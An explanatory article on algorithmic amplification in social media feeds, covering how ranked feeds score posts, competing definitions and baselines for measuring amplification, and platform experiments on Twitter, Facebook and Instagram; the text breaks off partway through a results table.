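# Algorithmic amplification: how ranking systems change what people see, and how the change is measured

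## How a ranked feed is put together

Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that a platform's ranking system gives some posts, compared with what they would have had under a different system. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all rely on recommender systems. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines these as algorithms that take a large set of items and determine which of them a user will see. They produce a ranked feed, in which posts are selected and ordered by predicting what the user will respond to. The older chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

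Critics have accused ranked feeds of spreading falsehoods, drawing people towards extremism and favouring one political side. Each accusation implies a comparison between the feed people saw and the one a different system would have shown them. Researchers have found several ways of estimating that second feed, and knowing how a ranked feed is put together helps in judging these methods.

### One visit

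X has published much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can trace most of the steps the system takes when a user opens it. The system first loads the user's recent history: the accounts she follows and the posts she has liked, replied to or shared.

Next, the system gathers candidates. The pool of available posts can run to billions, and scoring every post for every visitor would take far too much computation, so a first pass that needs less computation cuts the pool down. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a request through the 2025 version of X's code and found about 1,700 candidates. Some came from accounts the user follows. The rest were out-of-network posts, meaning posts from accounts the user does not follow. About 35 separate sources supplied them. In the 2023 version, about half of the candidates came from followed accounts, according to *Why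 Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026).

The system searches for out-of-network posts by similarity. According to the technical notes that X (2026) published with its code, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for every post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the largest totals become candidates. A post that this first pass misses cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored later.

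Fixed rules then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and old posts (in the 2025 version, those more than 48 hours old).

For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that she will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, quoting it, clicking on it, watching its video or lingering over it. Four of the 15 signal displeasure: marking the post as uninteresting, muting its author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

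Models predict how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts, explains Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Two users count as similar mainly when they have engaged with the same posts. Age, language and location help when an account is new, but matter less as the record of behaviour grows. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

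Even so, individual users remain hard to predict. In 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. Ranking systems are much better at predicting which posts will appeal to very many people or to a particular niche.

### From predictions to a score

The system now has 15 probabilities for every candidate and needs a single order. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

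score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

An invented example with two posts and two kinds of engagement shows how much depends on the weights.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score with replies weighted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 |

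Post A ranks higher with equal weights and post B ranks higher with the heavier reply weight, although the user, posts and predictions are the same. The two posts tie at 0.13 when one reply counts as much as three likes, and post B moves ahead when a reply counts for more than that.

Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or keep watching them. These predictions can be checked against later behaviour, but the weights given to them depend on what the platform wants more of. Li and Gao call the weights a judgement made by the platform, and platforms have changed them over time. In 2023 Twitter published weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one reply was worth 27 likes. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counted for 5.0. In 2018 Facebook weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like.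 It then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, and by 2020 it had cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

The weighted sum lets every kind of engagement substitute for every other at a fixed rate, so a post that will start no conversation can still rank high if enough people are likely to tap the like button. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility, and it holds whatever the weights are. The scores only put posts in order, so doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its audience. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by between two and four, but Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the tweet.

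### Moderation scores and hand-written rules

Engineers also add corrections to the weighted sum, which can change the order of posts. In the 2025 version of X's code, the system multiplied the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75 and the score of a reply by 0.75, so an out-of-network reply kept 0.5625 of its score. (These are the defaults in the code, and X can run the live system with other values.) If post B in the example is such a reply and post A is an original post from an account the user follows, B's score falls from 0.34 to 0.19, and A, at 0.20, ranks above B again.

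Another correction lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts. Without it, an account that a user often engages with would fill that user's feed.

Moderation also affects ranking. Platforms use classifiers, models that estimate how likely a post is to be spam, hate speech or something else the platform does not want. Based on that estimate, a platform can remove the post or rank it lower, which people call demotion or, pejoratively, shadowbanning. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe toxicity scores that are used this way as part of the overall ranking score. Accounts differ on when moderation happens. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) puts it at the start, before the search for candidates, while X also checks posts after ranking them and drops those its classifiers have marked as spam, violence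 or gore.

Demotion can have disproportionate effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading from user to user through a network and reduced each user's chance of seeing it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's final reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold because resharing died out early. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but the effect of a small demotion or promotion can grow or vanish as people reshare a post.

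Finally, the platform applies rules unrelated to the user's tastes. Some keep certain kinds of post away from a brand's advertisements or limit how many advertisements can appear in a row. Others give a new feature a prominent place. In X's 2025 code, the final step inserted about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, at fixed positions among the ranked posts.

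The user now sees her feed. Each display of a post counts as one impression, and whatever she does next, including scrolling past, becomes part of the history that the system will load on her next visit.

### Follows or recommendations

X draws on both followed and unfollowed accounts, but other platforms draw mostly on one or the other. In a feed built mainly on follows, the user's own choices determine the pool of posts. If the platform has a share button, the pool can also include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, but only when someone they follow shares them. Ranking only rearranges these posts, but the order largely determines which ones people see, because few people reach the end of the feed. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

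Whom a user follows matters much less in a feed built mainly on recommendation. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example. YouTube also relies heavily on recommendation, and any video on the site is a possible candidate. Both rank by somewhat different signals from X's. YouTube predicts how long the user will watch a video, and counts one she doesn't click on as zero minutes. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and playing time, and to give considerable weight to videos that people watch to the end.

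The difference matters to authors, who can build a following on the first kind of platform and rely on it. On the second kind, they have to find an audience more or less afresh for each post, and view counts vary widely. In figures from 2022 that Narayanan cites, a TikTok account's most viewed video had on average 64 times the views of its median video, and on YouTube the figure was 40 times. The difference also matters to researchers, who can use the list of accounts someone follows to build a chronological feed and compare it with the ranked one, but have no such obvious comparison for a user who follows hardly anyone.

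Amazon was recommending products in the late 1990s and Netflix began recommending films in 2000, but social platforms made recommendation central only in the 2010s. Facebook's early system, EdgeRank, was in use by 2010 and involved no machine learning. Engineers wrote a formula that gave an item higher priority the closer the user was to the poster, and lower priority as the item aged. It also weighted items by type, placing photos above text, for example. The resulting feed was roughly chronological. YouTube switched its target from clicks to watch time in 2012, after ranking by clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails. Twitter showed users posts and retweets from the accounts they followed in chronological order until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. ByteDance launched TikTok the same year, with recommendation as the core of the product.

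The language models behind chatbots have recently become part of the ranking pipeline. X's 2026 system makes its predictions with a model adapted from Grok, the company's chatbot, and still combines them in a weighted sum. X says it has removed every hand-designed input about the content of posts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that Meta is also working on combining language models with the ranking systems for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

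### Why nobody can live through both feeds

Suppose the user on X saw a hostile political post that morning, and someone blames the ranking system. That is a causal claim. It implies that under a different system, such as a chronological one, she would not have seen the post, or would have seen it lower down. The feed she would have been shown under the other system is her counterfactual feed.

A computer can often list the posts a user would have seen under a different ranking system. Lum and Lazovich point out that a platform could record how many impressions a group of accounts would have received under each of two systems, regardless of which one it used. But the computer cannot determine how the user would have responded to a feed she never got, including how long she would have stayed, whether she would have followed someone new, and whether she would have closed the app in a better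 mood. Showing her the other feed later does not answer these questions, because by then she has read the first one, new posts have arrived, and her earlier likes have changed the predictions. The feed she gets is also one of far more than two possibilities, since 100 posts can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways, according to testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021).

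Let Y(ranked) be the minutes she would spend with the ranked feed and Y(chronological) the minutes she would spend with the chronological feed. The effect of ranking on her is Y(ranked) − Y(chronological), but we can observe only one of the two terms.

Experimenters get around this by randomly assigning people to a treatment group, which receives the change under study, or a control group, which does not. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in age, politics and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The control group's average can then stand in for what the treatment group would have done without the change. If, to use invented numbers, users with the ranked feed average 40 minutes a day and users with the chronological feed average 30, ranking adds about 10 minutes on average, although it may add 30 for some people and reduce the time others spend. If users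 had picked their own feeds, the same gap would be weak evidence of ranking's effect, because people who seek out a chronological feed probably already differed from the rest.

Platforms run experiments of this kind all the time and call them A/B tests. Most are short, so their results can be misleading. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

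Another problem that random assignment does not solve is interference, where one user's treatment affects other users, including those in the control group. If the ranked feed shows the hostile post to many people in the treatment group and some of them reshare it, their followers in the control group can see it in their chronological feeds. Ranking has then made both groups' feeds more hostile, so the difference between the groups understates its effect. Authors can also spread the effect if they start writing the kind of post that ranks well, because their followers in both groups read the same posts. Narayanan's extreme example is the claim that social media damages democracy. If it does, people in the control group live in the damaged democracy too, so even an experiment that ran for years might find no difference between the groups.

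## What amplification means and what it is measured against

Random assignment gives researchers a comparison group, but they still have to decide which feed that group gets and what to count. Both decisions depend on what they mean by amplification, a word people use in several ways. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a non-profit organisation that studies disinformation, found that the term was still poorly defined across academia, civil society and industry.

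### Three meanings of the word

In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani reviewed definitions of amplification in draft laws and policy papers, asked people what they meant by the term, and found three ideas behind it.

In the familiar, counterfactual sense, amplification means extra reach compared with another system. The MIT researcher Dean Eckles gave US senators a definition of this kind in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021), with "some baseline algorithm" as the comparison. Lum and Lazovich adopted this definition in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute but changed the comparison to a "neutral baseline". They spend much of the essay doubting that a neutral baseline exists.

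In the distribution sense, to amplify a post is to show it. Several definitions imply this without stating it. One US bill, the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, covered personalised algorithms that make information more prominent "with respect to other information". Screen space and readers' time are limited, so showing any post makes it more prominent than whatever it displaced, and by this standard a platform amplifies everything in the feed.

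Daphne Keller, a lawyer who used to work at Google, uses a definition nearly as broad in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2021). She counts as amplification any feature that increases people's exposure to content beyond what basic hosting and transmission would provide. This includes rumours that WhatsApp users forward to one another, even though no ranking is involved. Keller concedes that the boundary is unclear, since one could say that putting a text anywhere on the internet amplifies it compared with print.

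In the agency sense, a platform amplifies a post when it shows it to people who did not ask for it or cannot tell why it appeared. Another US bill, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, exempted results that a user had specifically searched for, as well as any ordering that a reasonable user would understand, such as by date, by number of views, alphabetically or at random. But it is often hard to say what someone asked for. A person who searches for "politics" has asked for something, but perhaps not for the conspiracy theories about politicians that appear. Many people also use a recommender so that they do not have to ask. Even a simple rule can produce results that are hard to explain. Anyone can understand ranking by votes, but why a particular post came top depends on what thousands of voters did.

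The same post can count as amplified in one sense but not in another. Suppose a town councillor posts about a road closure, and 400 of her followers would have seen the post in a chronological feed. The ranked feed shows it to 300 of them and to nobody else. In the counterfactual sense, ranking has cut the post's reach by a quarter. In the distribution sense, the platform has amplified it to 300 people. In the agency sense, the platform has not amplified it if choosing to follow the councillor counts as asking for her posts. If the ranked feed also shows the post to 200 people who don't follow her, the platform has amplified it in all three senses.

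Most attempts to measure amplification use the counterfactual sense. A count of views is easier to get and may be all that matters for some kinds of content, and surveys can show whether people wanted what they saw. Neither isolates the effect of ranking, which a platform could change by ranking differently.

### What a usable measure has to specify

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, took up the counterfactual sense again and listed five requirements for a measure of it.

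Researchers should define the content they are measuring, because the amount of "fake news" on a platform varies greatly with the definition. They should report the instructions they gave human raters and how often the raters agreed, or, if software sorted the content, how often it wrongly included or excluded posts. They should also name the baseline, and they should count impressions rather than likes or shares, because people have little control over which posts appear in their feeds, while likes and shares reflect people's own choices more than the ranking.

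The remaining two requirements are harder to meet. A measure should separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of users' behaviour. If posts from a "purple party" get many impressions, the algorithm may be biased towards the party, or people may engage more with its posts. Researchers can try to separate the two effects by running an A/B test, by having participants follow a script (always clicking on the third recommended video, for example), or by tracking the order of events. They should also state the period that the measure covers, because authors and readers adjust to a new system, and in some experiments users took three to six months to do so.

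Stray and colleagues use the term "relative algorithmic amplification" for the change in how widely content spreads when one algorithm replaces another and users behave as before.

The last clause is a problem because users do not go on behaving as before. The assumption is probably close enough over a day or two, but over a year it can reverse the answer. Eckles gives the example of a relative whose political posts you dislike. A chronological feed might show you so many of them that you unfollow him, and you would then see fewer than the ranked feed would have shown you. Stray and colleagues accept that researchers may only ever be able to estimate the short-run effect. They compare it to an elasticity in economics, such as how much sales fall when a price goes up slightly and nothing else changes.

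### The amplification ratio

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) contains the best-known measure of amplification. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. The researchers compared this group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed.

They first defined the reach of a set of tweets, such as all the tweets by one party's legislators. Reach is the number of users in a given audience who encountered at least one tweet from the set on a given day. An encounter required at least half of the tweet to be on the screen for at least half a second, a rule that Twitter had built into its apps. The amplification ratio then compares reach in the two groups, allowing for their different sizes:

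amplification ratio = [(R_ranked ÷ N_ranked) ÷ (R_chronological ÷ N_chronological) − 1] × 100%

R is the reach of the tweets in each group and N is the number of users in the group. Suppose 6,000 users with the ranked feed and 1,000 with the chronological feed saw a party's tweets one day. The ranked group is four times as large, so at the chronological group's rate, 4,000 of the ranked group's users would have seen them. The ratio is therefore 6,000 ÷ 4,000 − 1, or 50%. Although it is called a ratio, it is a percentage change, so 0% means equal reach relative to group size, 100% means double and −50% means half.

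The researchers also added one user to each group's count to avoid dividing by zero. In the example, this lowers the result from 50% to 49.9%. The adjustment matters more for tiny audiences, and a set of tweets that nobody in either group saw would score −75%.

The ratio does not adjust for time spent on the app. If ranking keeps people scrolling for longer, they will see more of everything, and almost any set of tweets can have a ratio above 0%. A positive ratio for one party is therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than a difference between the ratios of two parties.

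### Why a party and its members can score differently

Even a comparison between parties depends on whether researchers treat a party as one author or as a collection of individuals. In an invented example, two parties have two politicians each, and one group of 100 users sees a chronological feed while another group of 100 sees a ranked feed. Every politician reaches 10 users in the chronological group and 20 in the ranked group, so all four have an individual amplification of 100%. The parties differ only in how much their two politicians' audiences overlap.

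| | Chronological feed | Party's reach | Ranked feed | Party's reach | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange party | Both politicians reach the same 10 users | 10 | Each reaches a different 20 users | 40 | +300% |
| Green party | Each reaches a different 10 users | 20 | Both reach the same 20 users | 20 | 0% |

The gap arises because reach counts a user once, however many of the party's tweets she sees. Ranking sends the second Orange politician's tweets to people the first has not reached, but it sends the second Green politician's tweets to people who have already seen a tweet from the party. Impressions count every view, so if every user in the example sees one tweet from each politician who reaches her, both parties go from 20 impressions to 40 and score 100%.

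Huszár and colleagues found differences in amplification between parties in most of the countries they studied, but no significant link between an individual politician's amplification and his or her party. They explain that both can be true because audiences overlap. Which figure to use depends on the question. The group figure is needed to learn how many voters hear from a party, and the individual figures to learn whether a politician would do better under another party's label.

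A few members with very large audiences can also dominate the group figure. To check for this, the researchers recalculated it many times with random selections of each party's members.

Researchers have also begun to use "amplification ratio" for a different quantity. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, defines it as the percentage by which a type of post is more common in an account's ranked feed than in the same account's chronological feed. If 15 of every 50 posts in the ranked feed are hostile, against 10 of every 50 in the chronological feed, this ratio is 50%. But if every account sees at least one hostile post a day whichever feed it uses, the ratio that Huszár and colleagues defined is 0%. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable, even when both use a chronological baseline.

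### Which feed to compare with

The choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. Suppose a post reaches 3,000 people in the ranked feed. If it would have reached 2,000 in a chronological feed, its amplification is 50%. If it would have reached 6,000 in a feed of the most popular posts, its amplification is −50%. If last year's ranking system would also have given it 3,000, its amplification is zero. Stray and colleagues consider none of the candidate baselines universally correct and advise researchers to compare several.

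**Chronological order** is the usual baseline. It is easy to explain, and some platforms offer it. But sorting by date is also an algorithm, and it favours people who post often or just before their followers open the app.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) builds the first of these advantages into a model of Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. In its version of a chronological feed, users see only the politicians and news outlets they retweeted the month before, each in proportion to how much it posts. When the researchers fitted the model to what users did under Twitter's actual system, visibility rose less than proportionally with posting. If that is right, prolific accounts will tend to look suppressed against a chronological baseline and occasional posters will tend to look amplified,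 even though nobody at the platform singled out either group. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred what users saw from what those users retweeted.

A strictly chronological feed is also open to spam, since a program that posts every few seconds will always be near the top. Keller asks whether you should see the same post 50 times if 50 accounts you follow retweet it. Most people would say no, but showing it only once is already a departure from chronological order. Twitter removed such duplicates from the feed of its chronological control group.

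She also expects a chronological feed to contain more "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking a platform's rules without doing so. Facebook has said that users produce a lot of this material wherever it draws the line, and it ranks such posts lower. That policy counts as negative amplification when measured against a chronological baseline. The baseline partly reflects Facebook's rules, because they determine what is borderline.

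A chronological baseline hardly makes sense on some platforms. A list of every new video on YouTube or every new song on Spotify would be useless. On Facebook, someone would have to decide whether the feed should include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that the user's friends have commented on.

Stray and colleagues count TikTok among the platforms where the comparison works best, because it has one central feed and its users follow accounts. But Eckles lists it with YouTube as a platform that has no obvious default, and warns that a law fixing one baseline for everyone "may lead to absurd conclusions". Eckles's view seems more accurate for the For You page, because replacing it with posts from followed accounts would change the pool of videos as well as their order, and the measured difference would mix the two effects. The same happens on X, to a lesser extent, whenever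 researchers compare a ranked feed containing out-of-network posts with a chronological feed that has none.

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses the platform's own early behaviour as a baseline. The study ran artificial accounts with set interests, recorded how often matching videos appeared before the system had noticeably adapted to the accounts, and then measured how far that rate rose. The increase reflects personalisation but leaves out any tendency of TikTok's system to favour certain videos from the start.

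**Random order** can make exposure less equal, as Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) found in *Random Isn't Always Fair*. Researchers who study fair ranking often treat it as the standard of equal exposure, but a system that shuffles posts normally shuffles only the candidates that survived the first pass, and some authors appear among those candidates far more often than others.

In their example, ten readers each have a pool of four candidate posts and see only the top one. There are ten authors, and one of them, J, has a post in every pool, usually ranked last. Under ranking, each author comes top for one reader and gets one impression. Under random order, J has a one-in-four chance with each reader and can expect 2.5 impressions, while six of the other authors can expect 0.75 each. Measured against this random baseline, amplification is −60% for J and 33% for those six authors, even though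 ranking gave all ten the same exposure. Something similar can happen on real platforms when a system fills out small candidate pools with popular posts that rank low for most readers.

Shuffling every post on the platform would avoid the problem with candidate pools, but it would fill the feed with strangers' posts in dozens of languages and make an author's exposure depend on how much he posted.

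**Popularity order** puts the posts with the most views or votes first. This gives more exposure to posts that already have it, and it encourages manipulation. Eckles and his co-workers observed groups that coordinated their posting during India's 2019 general election and got dozens of political hashtags onto Twitter's list of trending topics. As a baseline, popularity order also makes minority interests look heavily amplified. A post about one town's bus timetable would reach almost nobody in a feed of the world's most popular posts, so any system that shows it to the town's residents would count as amplifying it enormously.

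**An earlier version of the same system** is often the most practical comparison for a platform, because its engineers are deciding whether to replace one version with the next. In 2012 Facebook randomly assigned over a million Americans to a feed that ranked news from established outlets higher, and compared them with users who had the existing ranking. Such a test can show that a change in ranking matters, but not how either version compares with a chronological feed, and it can't detect any bias that the two versions share. Outsiders can seldom use this baseline because they would need a working copy of the old system.

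**No platform at all** is the most radical baseline, and Lum and Lazovich mention it only in passing. Most posts would have had almost no audience without the platform, so nearly all would show vast amplification, and for a post that would have had none, the ratio would require dividing by zero. The comparison may suit questions about social media as a whole, but it counts the effects of hosting, following and sharing as effects of ranking.

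*Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* (Wisniak and Belli, 2024) proposes figures that platforms could publish without running a second feed. One is the exposure that public figures get relative to their number of followers. Another is the share of that exposure that comes from followers and the share from everyone else. These figures would take little work to produce and be easy to read, but like a chronological baseline, they treat an account's following as a fair measure of the audience it should have.

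### When the baseline has absorbed the bias

A platform influences whom people follow by suggesting accounts, ordering search results and putting unfamiliar authors into people's feeds. If any of these favours certain accounts, those accounts gain followers, who then see their posts in a chronological feed too. A study that compares the ranked feed with the chronological one counts this extra audience as part of the neutral baseline and subtracts it. Lum and Lazovich conclude that, for the purpose of measuring amplification, "the algorithm" is the entire system and not just the model that ranks the main feed.

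They use a simulation to show how much this can hide. Their simulated platform has 100 accounts that differ only in whether the ranking system favours them. Each round has four steps.

1. Every account draws a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and posts it. The number stands for the account's interests in that round.
2. For each reader, the system calculates the distance between her number and every other account's number. A smaller distance means a more relevant post.
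3. The system subtracts a boost, b, from the distances of the favoured accounts. It then sorts the posts from the smallest result to the largest and shows the reader those at the top.
4. The reader follows each account in her feed with a probability of 5%.

If a favoured account is at a distance of 1.2 from the reader, a boost of 1 lowers its score to 0.2. Its post then ranks above one from an ordinary account at a distance of 0.3, although the favoured account's post is four times as far from her interests.

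After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich count how often the favoured accounts appear in ranked feeds over the next five rounds, and divide this by how often those accounts appear in chronological feeds built from the follow lists. A result of one means no amplification.

When the first 50 rounds had no boost and the last five had a large one, the result was about four, which matched the actual effect. The favoured accounts were getting roughly four times as many impressions as they would have in a chronological feed. When the boost was the same in every round, the result was one, whatever the size of the boost.

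Suppose, for illustration, that the favoured accounts are 20% of all accounts and the boost gives them 80% of the places in ranked feeds. If readers built their follow lists without a boost, the favoured accounts make up about 20% of those lists and therefore about 20% of chronological feeds. Their share of ranked feeds is then about four times their share of chronological feeds. If the boost was there all along, readers chose whom to follow from feeds in which the favoured accounts already had 80% of the places. Those accounts then make up roughly 80% of chronological feeds as well, so the ratio is about one.

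Lum and Lazovich also fixed the boost at 1 for the first 50 rounds and varied it afterwards. With a small later boost, the result fell below 1, so the favoured accounts seemed to be at a disadvantage while the system was still helping them. A platform that had reduced a bias without removing it could therefore appear to be holding the favoured accounts back. Even a very large later boost gave a result barely above 1.

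The simulation proves, by a single example, that a study can find no amplification against a chronological baseline despite strong and lasting favouritism. It does not show how much real studies miss, because its follow lists are tied more tightly to past ranking than they would be on a real platform. The simulated readers follow accounts by chance, whether or not they like the posts, and never unfollow anyone. They also don't arrive already knowing whom they want to follow, as people do with a prime minister or a football club. The figure of four also depends on the set-up, since accounts that make up a quarter of the population, for instance, can never have more than four times their fair share of a feed. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge that the model is far simpler than any platform, and say they chose it because they could define a baseline that everyone would accept as neutral only in so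 simple a world.

How much the problem affects a study depends on how users in its baseline built their follow lists. Users in Twitter's control group never had the ranked home feed after 2016, so it could not directly influence whom they followed. They still got account suggestions, search results and trending topics, and saw retweets by people who had the ranked feed, so the platform's earlier choices about what to promote could have had some influence on their lists. A user who switches between the two feeds on her own account is more exposed to the problem, because the ranked feed may have introduced her to many of the accounts she follows.

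## Experiments that platforms ran on their own users

Only a platform can change the feeds of millions of people at random and record which posts reach their screens. Twitter began doing so in 2016. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did it on a smaller scale with university researchers during the 2020 US election. The published results of both experiments describe the ranking systems of 2020.

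### Parties and politicians on Twitter

Huszár and colleagues worked with an unusually large control group. Twitter randomly chose whether to include each new account in the experiment, and accounts that started with the chronological feed kept it permanently. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* reports 11,617,373 accounts with the chronological feed and 46,470,596 with the ranked feed. Many of these accounts were dormant or bots, but nearly two million in the control group were active on a typical day.

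The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They chose countries where they could find most legislators' accounts and where the control group contained at least 100,000 users. They excluded Turkey, which had enough users, because they could identify only 110 of its 600 legislators. They calculated each party's daily amplification ratio between 1 April and 15 August 2020, counting only readers in the party's own country.

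Every party reached more people in the ranked feed, and some had ratios above 200%. To look for a political tilt, the researchers compared each country's largest mainstream left-wing party with its largest mainstream right-wing party. The right-wing party had the higher ratio in six of the seven countries. In Germany the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was widest in Canada, where the Liberals had a ratio of 43% and the Conservatives 167%. Ranking therefore nearly doubled the Conservatives' audience relative to the Liberals' (2.67 ÷ 1.43 = 1.87). In the United Kingdom, Labour had a ratio of 112% and the Conservatives 176%, so ranking increased the Conservatives' audience by about 30% relative to Labour's.

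The researchers found no consistent pattern across countries of ranking favouring the party in government, which was one possible explanation for the results because ministers attract attention. The British Conservatives were in office at the time, but the Canadian Conservatives were in opposition. Leaving out prime ministers, leading ministers and their opposition counterparts in the two countries made little difference to the results.

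Ratios varied far more among individual politicians than among parties. Some politicians had ratios of up to 400%, while others reached fewer people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the researchers found no significant link between a politician's ratio and their party. Parties can still differ as groups because their members' audiences overlap, but the gap between parties is not evidence that Twitter held back individual left-wing politicians.

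The study also tested the common belief that ranking favours extremes. In Japan, France, Spain and Germany, the researchers compared six far-left or far-right parties, including Spain's Vox and Germany's AfD, with mainstream parties. These six generally had lower ratios. This is evidence against the belief for elected politicians, but the comparison leaves out people who hold no office, and they post most of the extreme material on a platform.

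The experiment probably underestimated the real effects for two reasons. Users in the ranked group could switch temporarily to a chronological feed on their phones, but the researchers still counted them as having the ranked feed. Interference between the groups also tends to hide differences. The ratios apply to the version of the system in use in mid-2020, because the system kept changing, partly as Twitter's engineers used comparisons with the control group to improve it.

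The experiment doesn't explain why right-wing parties gained more. In a statement published with the study, Twitter said the research established what was happening, and that finding out why would be much harder. Twitter regarded amplification as a problem only if it came from the algorithm's design rather than from how people interact with it. Comparing feeds can't separate these two causes, because both shape a ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently.

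### News outlets and the choice of ratings

Legislators write only a small part of the political material on Twitter, so Huszár and colleagues also studied tweets by any user that linked to US news articles. They used ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, two organisations that place news outlets on a scale from left to right. The AllSides ratings covered about 100 million tweets linking to 6.3 million articles, and the Ad Fontes ratings about 89 million tweets linking to 5.1 million.

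With the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones. It amplified the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left, which had a ratio of 12%. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had an unusually low ratio of 10.5%. The other categories differed little from one another, although neutral outlets again had a significantly lower ratio than most.

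The results differ because Ad Fontes tends to place left-leaning outlets closer to the centre than AllSides does, though the two organisations largely agree on which outlets are on the right. For example, AllSides rates the news pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates them as neutral. AllSides puts Vox and BuzzFeed in its leftmost category, and Ad Fontes puts them one step closer to the centre. Ratios differ a good deal between outlets in the same category (16% for Vox and −2% for BuzzFeed), so moving a few widely read outlets can change a category's ratio.

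The evidence for a right-wing advantage is therefore weaker for news than for parties. The advantage over the left is small, and its size depends on whose ratings are used. The lower amplification of centrist outlets is a more robust finding because it appears with both sets of ratings.

The smaller percentages for news do not necessarily mean that ranking matters less there. Reach counts each user only once a day, which limits the ratio for content that most people already see. If 60% of users with a chronological feed saw at least one link from a category each day, its ratio could not exceed 67% even if every user with a ranked feed saw one.

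### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Twitter's records could show what people saw, but not whether it changed their minds. Meta's experiments combined similar records with surveys. Seventeen academics designed the experiments with Meta's researchers as part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random part of the sample and kept the ranked feed for the rest. The samples included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, covering the last weeks of the campaign, the vote and the dispute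 over the result.

Participants had consented after seeing an invitation at the top of their feeds. They could answer five surveys, share their activity on the platform and let the researchers track their internet use elsewhere. Few people accepted. For a companion experiment with the same kind of recruitment, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw the invitation and about 1.3% consented.

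The participants were heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the research team's summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore reduced time spent by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer describes the fall as 73%, but that figure is the ranked group's lead over the average user. Some participants spent the time elsewhere, and Iyer reports increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube.

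The chronological feed also changed the mix of posts. The table shows the changes the team reported. The last column gives the same differences with the chronological feed as the baseline.

| Content | Average share of feed | Change in share with chronological feed | Ranked feed relative to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | −13% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | −5% |
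| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | −41% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | −18% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | +75% |
| Uncivil, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease | No increase found |

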